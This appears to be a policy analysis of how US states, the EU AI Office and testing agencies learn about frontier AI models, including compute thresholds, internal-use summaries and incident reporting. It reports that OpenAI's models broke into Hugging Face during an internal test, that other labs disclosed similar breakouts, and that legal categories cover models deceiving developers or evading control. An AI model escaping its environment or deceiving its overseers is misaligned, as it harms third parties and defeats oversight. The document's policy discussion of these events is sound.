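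In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, are exceptions that did exceed 10^26 FLOP, and that methods new in 2026 make training about three times as efficient. If so, a model that once took 3 × 10^26 FLOP would now take 10^26, and another improvement of the same size would bring it down to about 3 × 10^25. These are one outsider's estimates, but they show how a fixed threshold that catches the strongest model one year may miss an equally capable model trained with less computing power the next.

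### What this means for laws at 10^26 and 10^25

If the federal rule had survived, most of Anthropic's 2026 models would probably not have triggered a notice on their own. But one larger training run would have been enough for BIS to start asking questions. The proposed questions covered any current or planned work on dual-use foundation models, so officials could have used a notice about one model to learn about smaller related ones.

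The way a law adds up compute matters for models built in stages. Suppose a company spends 6 × 10^25 FLOP on a base model, later adds 3 × 10^25 of further pre-training, and finishes with 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

The proposed federal rule counted fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training, but its trigger was "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations. The company could have argued that it had done three separate runs, each below the threshold. SB 53 adds the computing power used for the original training to that used for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change, so the model in the example would count as a frontier model in California.

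The same rule could cover some Claude models that look exempt. Nesov thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are both likely continuing to train older base models. SB 53 would count the earlier training, but McCandlish's clarification, as backslashN relays it, does not settle whether Anthropic's figures include it.

Anthropic itself almost certainly remains covered. Under SB 53, a company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has trained, or started to train, one model using more than 10^26 operations. It is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The set of models that individually count as frontier models may shrink, which would narrow any duty that applies model by model.

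The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, above which a developer must notify the AI Office, works much better. A model trained with a fifth of the computing power in California's limit would still be at twice the EU threshold. The EU also counts cumulatively, and the Act's preamble includes fine-tuning and the computing power used to generate synthetic training data. SB 53's definition does not mention synthetic data, which matters for distilled models because their own training may take little computing power.

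California could lower its threshold to 10^25, but the lower threshold would then cover many models well behind the frontier, and further gains in efficiency would eventually make it outdated too. The state's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations by January 1, 2027. The deadline for public input was June 1, 2026, six months before Kaplan published his figures.

### Other triggers

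Revenue is easy to check from company accounts. California's SB 53 already uses it, but as a second test on top of compute. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a $100 million threshold to an earlier version of the bill to spare small start-ups, and the final law raised it to $500 million. Revenue would work poorly as the only trigger because it would miss a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell and include large companies that train no frontier models. It is also out of date, since SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year.

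A trigger based on capability is much closer to what officials worry about. A law could require a report when a model can, for example, find and exploit software flaws without human help. Timing is a problem, because a developer has to train a model before anyone can test it. The developer would usually run the tests itself, so a company that tested badly, or never tested an internal version, might have nothing to report.

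Pretraining loss is a partial answer, because developers can measure it before the model is finished. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies set common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Governments could attach a reporting duty to the same measurements, and might learn of important changes that way. For example, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

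But a loss trigger would miss the kind of gain that separated o3 from GPT-4o. Lorica notes that Anthropic also worries a limit on pre-training would give companies a reason to push harder on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. Loss measurements are also hard to compare, since OpenAI measured loss on text from its own private code. A regulator would need a common test set and a way to keep it out of the training data.

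The remaining option is to cover any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research. The total would include failed runs, small experiments and the cost of training a large model that exists only to teach smaller ones. The rule would still apply if a company moved from one huge run to many efficient ones, whether or not a model ever went on sale. Spending is probably the best basic trigger for officials trying to learn about internal work, with a compute trigger added to give them advance notice of very large runs.

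A spending threshold would still miss a small team that cheaply copied published methods or distilled someone else's model. It would also need careful accounting rules, because a company such as Google also spends research money on many things other than frontier AI. Anthropic's proposal to publish how it divides its computing power between kinds of work would help with this accounting, but a regulator would need the same breakdown from every company and a way to audit it.

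## What California, New York and Illinois are told

No general federal rule requires labs to report training, so the main compulsory reports in the United States go to the states. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 also starts at the beginning of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

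### Who has to report in California

Most duties in SB 53 apply only to large frontier developers, which are companies that meet both the 10^26 FLOP and $500 million revenue tests. According to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer that meets only the first test must still report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each model it releases. It does not have to publish a safety framework or send the state anything about internal use. A well-funded laboratory with no products to sell would be in this group, even though its own staff might be the only people using its models.

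Nearly everything in the law depends on the term "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
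- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

This leaves out much of what an official might want to know about a lab. If a developer found that its model now does half of the company's research, for example, it would have nothing to report unless it had also assessed whether this could lead to harm on that scale.

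### What developers publish

A large frontier developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and follow it. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also describe how the company reviews its safeguards before it releases a model or uses it "extensively internally". The company chooses its own standards. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) says the bill "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they deal with these risks.

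The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change, so officials may learn of a weaker rule up to a month after the company adopts it.

The second public document is a transparency report, which a developer must publish when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic version covers the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and say how far outside evaluators took part. A system card, the long technical document that many developers already publish with a model, can serve as the report.

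SB 53 does not require a transparency report for internal use, because it defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. Sharing a model with outsiders mainly so that they can develop or test it does not count as deployment either. A company that used a new model internally for six months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, would not have to publish a transparency report until launch.

Officials read both documents on the developer's website, as the public does. The developer can redact trade secrets and security details. It must keep the unredacted versions for five years, but SB 53 does not require it to send them to the state.

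### The internal-use risk summary

For unreleased models, California relies on confidential summaries that large frontier developers must regularly send to Cal OES, the state's emergency-services office. The summaries cover "any assessment" a developer makes of whether using its frontier models internally could lead to a catastrophe. An earlier version of the bill would have made developers publish risk assessments for internal models. The Assembly committee lists the switch to confidential summaries among the changes legislators made to address opposition.

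The Reason Foundation reads SB 53 as requiring a filing every quarter, even when nothing has changed. The word "any" also supports a narrower reading, in which a company that made no assessment during the quarter has nothing to summarise. The law does not say how often a company must assess internal use, how thoroughly, or at what stage of a model's development.

The company's own framework partly fills this gap. If a developer has promised to assess every model before staff use it widely, it must do so, and the assessments then go into its summaries. A developer that has promised only an annual review may have one assessment a year to report. A company that looks more carefully for danger therefore has to tell the state more, which gives it an incentive to look less carefully.

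The summary can also be short. SB 53 lists the facts that Cal OES must ask for in incident reports, but it has no such list for summaries. A developer does not have to name the model, say how many employees use it, describe the tests or attach the assessment. A page stating that the company had assessed its most capable internal model and found the risk acceptable might well comply. The law also does not define "internal use", so a company could argue that a model undergoing a safety test is still in development and leave anything that went wrong during the test out of its summary.

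Cal OES's public page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to one secure portal for both incident reports and internal-use summaries. It repeats the statute's sentence about the summaries without adding details such as a template or a list of questions.

Timing is another weakness. Developers file every three months by default, but a developer can set "another reasonable schedule" by informing Cal OES in writing, and the law does not require Cal OES to approve it. Even the default can be too slow. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it on April 7, 2026. A developer in the same position would tell Cal OES a week before the announcement if its quarterly filing fell on the last day of March, but more than three weeks after the announcement if it fell at the end of April. Developers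 must also send written updates "as appropriate", which leaves the timing of urgent news largely to them.

Cal OES must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The summaries are also exempt from the California Public Records Act, so journalists and researchers cannot request them. This secrecy makes it easier for companies to be candid about weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether they are.

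Almost nothing about the filings is public so far. The Cal OES page gives no count of them, and the law does not require one. The Reason Foundation worries that the summaries could become a formality unless Cal OES analyses them and shares what it learns. A skilled reader could still learn something from a series of thin summaries. For example, if a company described its safeguards in detail one quarter and didn't mention them the next, Cal OES would have good reason to ask the company why.

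### Critical safety incidents

All frontier developers, large or not, must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. The report includes the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it was associated with internal use. If the developer learns more later, it may amend the report but does not have to.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, which could be the police, within 24 hours. Cal OES may not be the first to hear about the most urgent cases.

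SB 53 counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

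Under the first category, the theft of a model's weights is not reportable on its own, even if a foreign intelligence service steals those of the world's most capable model. According to the Assembly committee, legislators narrowed some of the categories to cases of actual harm.

The definition faced its first big challenge in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal cybersecurity test. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

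The Institute for Law & AI said it was "far from clear" whether the break-in would trigger the reporting duties in all three state laws. The first three categories fit poorly, since there were no reported deaths or injuries and the damage was nowhere near catastrophic. The fourth fits better, because OpenAI had set up the test to measure hacking, so it was arguably not "designed to elicit" deception of OpenAI itself. But a model can get around a control without deceiving anyone, and a developer would also have to conclude that the episode showed a materially higher risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The developer makes both judgements before Cal OES sees anything.

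*OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (The Next Web) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, and that none of these events triggered California's law either. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen that law, SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

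On November 18, Newsom released recommendations to expand incident reporting and require transparency about automated AI research (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The reporting rules in SB 53 have not changed.

Beginning on January 1, 2027, Cal OES must also send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. If the office applied Snow's reading of the threshold all year, the first report may contain very little. The requirement covers only incidents, so the report might not mention the internal-use summaries.

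### What New York adds

New York's legislature passed RAISE in 2025 and then rewrote it to match California's law much more closely. The rewritten text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses California's thresholds and its four kinds of incident. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) welcomed this as an alternative to a patchwork of conflicting state laws. A developer should be able to reuse much of its California paperwork. But New York requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the company handles each topic, while California requires only a description of its approach.

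The main new document is a disclosure statement that a large frontier developer must file before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model even partly in New York. According to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the statement lists the names under which the company does business, its main address and New York offices, and three people who can answer officials' questions. The company renews it every two years, or sooner if the information materially changes.

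Privately held companies must also name everyone who owns at least 5%, and anyone who did in the previous five years. Publicly traded companies must name only owners of 50% or more, so a company with widely spread shares may have nobody to list. The ownership list could help an official notice a foreign investor or a founder with unusual control. But the state does not learn from registration which models a company has, and neither New York nor California requires companies to report that a training run has started.

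New York receives its own internal-use summaries, and its law on them is somewhat stronger because a developer needs the office's agreement to depart from the three-month schedule (New York State Senate, *Reporting*, 2026). The summary still covers "any assessment", so a company that does few assessments can send little to either state.

RAISE requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so, if that comes earlier. A company therefore cannot delay the report just by keeping its investigation open. But because New York uses California's definition of an incident, it would get faster reports of the same narrow set of events. If RAISE had been in force in July, there would have been much the same question about whether the Hugging Face break-in qualified.

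New York can ask for more without passing another law. The New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026) allows the office to consider additional reporting requirements, including information after an incident and copies of safety frameworks. The office could perhaps use this power to set minimum contents for the internal-use summary. The reporting section of California's SB 53 authorises Cal OES to make only regulations that recognise federal reporting standards.

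RAISE applies only to frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A developer could argue that a model it trained in Texas and used only in San Francisco was outside the law until launch. The argument would be weaker if engineers in a New York office also used the model.

The office that will receive all this, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) in New York's Department of Financial Services, is new and small. Governor Kathy Hochul announced its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Funding may be less of a problem than staffing, because registered developers must share the system's running costs. DIGIT has opened registration ahead of the January 1 deadline, and the state's attorney general announced a separate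 AI enforcement unit on November 17 (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). DIGIT's first annual report is not due until 2028.

### Illinois, and the three laws compared

Illinois's SB 315 also combines safety frameworks with incident reporting, and adds independent audits from 2028. According to KPMG, developers will report critical safety incidents to both the attorney general and IEMA-OHS, the state's emergency-management and homeland-security agency. In California and New York, ordinary incident reports go to a single office, so Illinois is the only one of the three states where the attorney general gets them automatically.

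| Report | Trigger | Content | Timing | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (California, New York) | Being a large frontier developer | How the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk | Yearly review; 30 days to publish a material change | Public |
| Transparency report (California, New York) | Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Basic facts; large developers add summaries of risk assessments | At or before release | Public |
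| Internal-use summary (California) | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | A summary, with no minimum content | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule set by the developer | Cal OES, confidential |
| Internal-use summary (New York) | Same as California | Same as California | Every three months, or a schedule DIGIT accepts | DIGIT, confidential |
| Incident report (California) | Critical safety incident | Date, description, why it qualifies, any link to internal use | 15 days after discovery | Cal OES, confidential |
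| Incident report (New York) | Same as California | Same as California | 72 hours after determination or reasonable belief | DIGIT, confidential |
| Urgent notice (California, New York) | Incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | The incident | 24 hours | Police or another appropriate authority |
| Registration (New York) | Work on a frontier model at least partly in the state | Names, addresses, major owners, contacts | By January 1, 2027, then every two years or after a material change | DIGIT; list of companies public |
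| Incident report (Illinois) | Critical safety incident | The incident | Duty begins at the start of 2027 | IEMA-OHS and the attorney general |

### Two assessments

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, supports this approach. It calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. A state that had written detailed rules for 2025's models would probably be rewriting them now.

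*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 mainly as a way to collect evidence. Legislating too early may lock in bad policies and waiting may leave the public exposed, so the law has companies disclose what they know while the state works out what else it needs. The report says California still has to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and discusses how officials should sort the reports they receive. Two of its writers, Michael Chen and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, have since moved to Cal OES and Anthropic respectively.

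Both reports came out before California's first annual incident report, so they are better evidence about the law's design than about its results. SB 53's public disclosures have so far been its most useful source of evidence, because they let an official compare the companies' frameworks and hold each company to what it wrote. The confidential disclosures could be more valuable, since they concern models that nobody outside the companies can examine, but a one-page summary, with no report of the year's best-known AI incident, gives the state little evidence.

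### How reports can reach other states and Washington

In California, Cal OES and the attorney general may send incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, appropriate state agencies or the federal government. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. They don't have to forward any report, and they have no deadline for deciding, so a federal agency could learn about an incident weeks after Cal OES does, or not at all.

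California's sharing clause also covers reports from employees but does not mention internal-use summaries. That omission may not prohibit sharing the summaries, but together with the need-to-know rule it gives a cautious Cal OES lawyer good reason to refuse a federal agency's request for them.

New York's clause is broader, allowing DIGIT to send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. From 2027, a federal official seeking a developer's internal-use summary might therefore have a better chance of getting it from New York than from California, even if both states had received nearly identical documents.

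The need for confidentiality is a practical obstacle to sharing reports. New York's law protects reports that New York shares from requests under the state's public-records law, but another state or a federal agency would normally apply its own rules to its copy. DIGIT would want to know that the recipient could keep a report confidential before sending it.

In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Lawfare, September 2026), Narayan proposes that states use an existing platform for financial regulation as a secure channel for sharing these reports. The idea suits New York because DIGIT sits inside a financial regulator, and it would be much quicker than building a new system in every state. However, the other states would receive only the same thin summaries that developers had already filed.

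### Could Washington override the state laws?

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. *From Transparency to Oversight*, a law-firm commentary on JD Supra, explains that the order exposed laws such as RAISE to federal review and lawsuits but did not itself cancel them. A challenge would need further action by an agency or a court. Meanwhile, New York is registering developers, and California's governor is proposing stronger rules.

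Congress could replace the state laws with a federal one. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that the core elements of the state laws are inspiring a possible federal bill. A federal law that barred states from regulating frontier AI could end all the filings in the table, while one that set a national minimum could leave them in place.

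California and New York have prepared for a milder outcome, in which a federal system exists alongside their own. Each state can recognise a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standards instead, but it breaks state law if it fails to meet them after making that choice. So even voluntary federal guidance could become binding on a company that chose to follow it.

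The two states would end up with different information. California can recognise a federal standard under which developers report only to Washington, and SB 53 does not require them to send Cal OES a copy. New York requires developers to send DIGIT copies of their federal incident reports when they file them. Developers would still have to file internal-use summaries in both states, because the federal option replaces only the rules on incidents.

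## What the European Union's AI Office is told

The EU AI Act gives officials more detail about individual models than any American state law does. Much of that detail comes through a voluntary code that most leading Western developers have signed. Officials usually receive it when a model goes on the European market, which may be months after the company's own staff started using the model.

### Duties in the Act

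The Act's strictest rules for models cover "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". These models can do a wide range of tasks and are capable enough that their failure or misuse could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model is in this group once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. Developers can know before training ends that a model will reach the threshold, according to the Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that the duty extends to the planning stage. The AI Office may therefore learn of a training run before it begins. No American law currently requires such advance notice.

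The notice needs only enough information to show that the model meets the threshold. A training run slightly above 10^25 FLOP therefore leads to the same notice as one a hundred times larger. The developer can also argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model as posing systemic risk, but it has to find out about the model some other way.

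One notice may also cover a lot of later work. Under the Commission's guidelines, as PPC Land quotes them, a model's lifecycle begins at "the start of the large pre-training run", and the developer's later work on it counts as part of the same model. A company that makes a model much stronger through reinforcement learning would therefore not have to send a new notice.

Article 55 adds four duties, as summarised by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University: evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyberattack and physical intrusion. Developers must also keep technical documentation up to date. The AI Office automatically receives only the notification and the incident reports, and officials have to request any other information covered by these duties.

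### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code of Practice specifies documents and deadlines for meeting the Act's general duties. Independent experts drafted it at the Commission's request. Its Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk, sets out ten commitments (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025).

A company that signs must first write a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, which safeguards it will need as its models become more dangerous, and whether governments have any influence on its decisions. In the framework, the company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk any of its models has reached so far. California's law does not require this forecast, which could give officials months of warning.

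The company then writes a Model Report for each model, although closely related models can share one. The report includes:

- what the model can do, how the company trained it, and how the company has used it, including to build, oversee or test other models
- why the company considers the risks acceptable, and what would undermine that conclusion
- the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each
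- the safeguards, their limitations, and the kinds of attacker that the security measures should stop
- any available reports from outside evaluators
- how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI
- discoveries that change the wider risk, such as a much more efficient architecture or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow

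The random samples are valuable because an official can read them and judge whether the company's scoring was sensible. The AI Office can ask for more if five are not enough. The description of past and planned use is also more specific than anything California or New York requires in an internal-use summary.

| Document | When the AI Office receives it |
|---|---|
| Notification | Within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP or learning that the model will |
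| Framework | Within five business days of the company confirming it, which must happen within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release |
| Model Report | By the time the model goes on the EU market |
| Updated Model Report | Within five business days of the company confirming the update |
| First incident report | Two to 15 days after the company learns of its model's involvement |

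The AI Office can let a company acting in good faith deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days late. The company must still send an interim version without delay, including its reasons for going ahead and any discoveries that change the wider risk.

After release, the company must update the report if something undermines its conclusion that the risks are acceptable. Further training, new tools, a different use of the model, or a near miss could all undermine it. The company must also send an update on each of its most capable models on the market at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, the company is less than a month from releasing a stronger one, or the model is about as safe as one the company has already assessed.

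Companies send the AI Office both the framework and the Model Report without the redactions that California allows in public versions. They can withhold information from the Model Report only if national security law requires it. An American developer could therefore leave out test results that the US government had classified.

Suppose a developer reserves the chips for a new model on March 1, 2027. It notifies the Commission by March 15, confirms its framework by April 12, and sends the framework to the AI Office by April 19. Training ends in May, staff start using the model in June, and customers get it on December 1. The Model Report is due that day, or by December 22 with the full extension. Officials would have known since March that the model was coming, but the developer would not have had to send them any test results during the six months of internal use.

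Signatories promise to run lighter evaluations throughout a model's development and to continue only if they judge the risks acceptable, but they do not have to send the AI Office the results as they get them.

### Incident deadlines

A signatory must report a serious incident if its model was directly or indirectly involved, or if the company has good reason to suspect that it was. The deadline depends on the harm:

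- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights, even by the model itself
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights

The first report covers the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response. The root cause analysis can come later. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

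The cybersecurity category has no casualty or dollar threshold, so it fits the Hugging Face break-in much better than California's definition does. The Code covers incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which the Commission reads as starting with pre-training. This counts against OpenAI if it argues that it was still testing the models and had not put them on the market. That argument would be weak if any of the models involved were later versions of one already on sale in Europe.

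### Who signed, and who did not

When the Commission published its first list of signatories in August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed the whole Code. Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has committed to giving the AI Office the same safety documents as the full signatories. Meta refused to sign, and no leading Chinese developer was on the list.

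Signing the Code has a practical benefit. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the Commission concentrates on whether signatories follow the Code, while other companies must show that they comply in some other way. CSET says signatories enjoy a "presumption of conformity" with the Act, but the Code itself states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

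The AI Office can still learn quite a lot from Meta. The Act requires the company to notify the Office and to report incidents "without undue delay", though it sets no deadline in days. Meta also publishes a safety framework. But it has not promised to send a Model Report at launch, so officials would have to request the same information and know what to ask for. Officials can test a Chinese model themselves if anyone can download its weights, but they would still depend on the company to learn how it trained the model or what stronger versions it has kept.

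### Models still in training

Most of the duties begin when a developer places a model on the EU market. The Act defines this as first making the model available there in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Giving a model to a single business partner in Europe would probably count. A developer that launched only in the United States could delay its Model Report until it launched in Europe.

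If the developer intends to sell the model in Europe, the notification can come before the training run starts. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that obligations apply from the beginning of pre-training.

The duties are much weaker if the developer doesn't plan to release the model. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market or into service. The developer could therefore say in good faith that it had nothing to notify. If it decided a year later to release the model, the AI Office would first hear of it then.

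### Models that only staff use

The AI Act does not mention internal use, which California's SB 53 explicitly covers. Pistillo (2025) argues in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that the Act covers most internal use, but treats the question as open.

His best argument depends on the difference between a model and an AI system, which combines a model with the software, tools and permissions that make it useful. The Act applies to systems that a company "puts into service", which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". A lab that gave an internal coding agent to its engineers in Dublin would fit this definition. Under Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, if a company builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. Engineers rarely work with a model on its own, so this reading would cover nearly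 every internal model that European staff use.

Pistillo also finds some support in the Commission's guidelines, which list use "for internal processes" as an example of placing a model on the market. He points out that the opposite reading would have the odd result that the Act covers an internal system built on a weak, specialised model but exempts one built on the company's most capable model.

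Two other provisions could cover systems that a company builds or runs outside Europe. The Act applies to anyone in the EU who uses an AI system, and to foreign companies if people in the EU use a system's output. A lab might, for instance, run an automated researcher in California and send the results to its team in Paris. But these provisions apply to systems, and the notification and systemic-risk duties apply to models, so officials would still need recital 97, or something like it, to demand a Model Report.

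The main argument on the other side is the Act's wording. Legislators wrote "placing on the market or putting into service" for AI systems, but only "placing on the market" for general-purpose models. Pistillo concedes that stretching "placing on the market" to include a company's own use would remove most of the difference between the two phrases. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

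Recital 97 also contains an exception that helps the companies. The duties do not apply to a model used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The scope of this exception depends largely on how "essential" is interpreted. A lab would struggle to use it for a model that writes the code for its products and helps train the next model, but would have a better case for a model that only runs exploratory experiments.

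EU courts use recitals to interpret a law but do not let them override its articles. Pistillo relies on this rule to dismiss a different recital that would help developers. The same rule weakens his best argument, because the step from an internal system to a marketed model appears only in the recitals.

The remaining exemption, in Article 2(6), covers models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. A general-purpose model that also drafts contracts or fixes product bugs would not qualify. It is less clear whether a model built only to do AI research would, because the Act treats product-oriented research differently from scientific research but defines neither.

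Pistillo looks for a definition of scientific research in REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which limits it to controlled conditions and less than one tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, a small model trained to behave deceptively so that researchers can study deception would be exempt, but a model that finds ways to use the company's chips more efficiently would not. He acknowledges that scale is an imperfect test, since CERN's particle collider is enormous and plainly scientific. A company would probably prefer the definition in the EU's data-protection law, whose preamble counts applied and privately funded research as scientific.

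On balance, the case for coverage is good if a lab's European staff use the model to build products, and poor if only a research team in California uses it.

Whichever side is right, the AI Office can learn about some internal use. A Model Report for a released model has to describe how the company has used that model. A private version of a released model, such as one without safety filters, is arguably the same model under the guidelines. The clearest gap is a newly pre-trained model that the company has not released anywhere. Pistillo cites METR's finding that companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of their public ones in February and March 2026. If a company never releases a new model, the AI Office may never be told about it.

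### The first four months of enforcement

Developers of new models have had these duties since August 2025. Orrick notes that developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. For the first year the Commission relied on informal cooperation. On August 2, 2026, it gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

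The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in Europe, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. He describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. The Office now expects companies to have their documentation ready. It has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on other companies' models.

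The Commission does not appear to have published how many notifications it has received. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting assumed that only five to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. They also cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years. Even a dozen companies could give the AI Office a lot to read, since each Model Report includes every relevant evaluation and each company may have several models.

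The Office has few people to do that reading. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The drafters had called for 100 people in the AI safety unit and 200 working on the Act overall. They also warned that nobody at the Office was assigned to follow developments at the frontier.

The Hugging Face break-in became public just before the new powers took effect. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). If he is right, OpenAI did not tell the AI Office before it told the public. The Commission could not yet have fined the company for that.

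The Commission has since taken a harder tone. On September 11, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI. But the Commission would not say which versions of their models were available in the EU, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. Availability in the EU determines which models already require a Model Report.

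The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, took effect on July 27. It delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants, but left the duties for general-purpose models in place, as the independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. It also made the AI Office solely responsible for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. If the Act covers a lab's internal coding agent at all, the agent would probably be one of these systems, so the lab would deal with a single regulator.

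Better access would not solve every problem. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that the Office still depends on each company's own view of what "safe" means, which test results are conclusive and when to stop testing. The Code helps a little by requiring signatories to justify their criteria for acceptable risk, but officials cannot easily compare companies that use different criteria. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would reveal these choices without dictating them. Hungary has proposed going further by putting EU safety teams inside the labs.

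## How governments get models before release

European officials mostly read what a developer writes about its model. Testers at CAISI in the United States and at UK AISI can run the model themselves, sometimes before release, but only if the developer agrees to give them access. The terms of access and the list of agencies that have it both changed several times in 2026.

### From promises to agreements

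In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that outside experts would test their models before release. That November, at the Bletchley Park summit in England, a slightly larger group of companies agreed that governments should take part in testing before and after release. These promises were voluntary and set no schedule, so a company could keep them by giving officials a nearly finished model a few days before launch.

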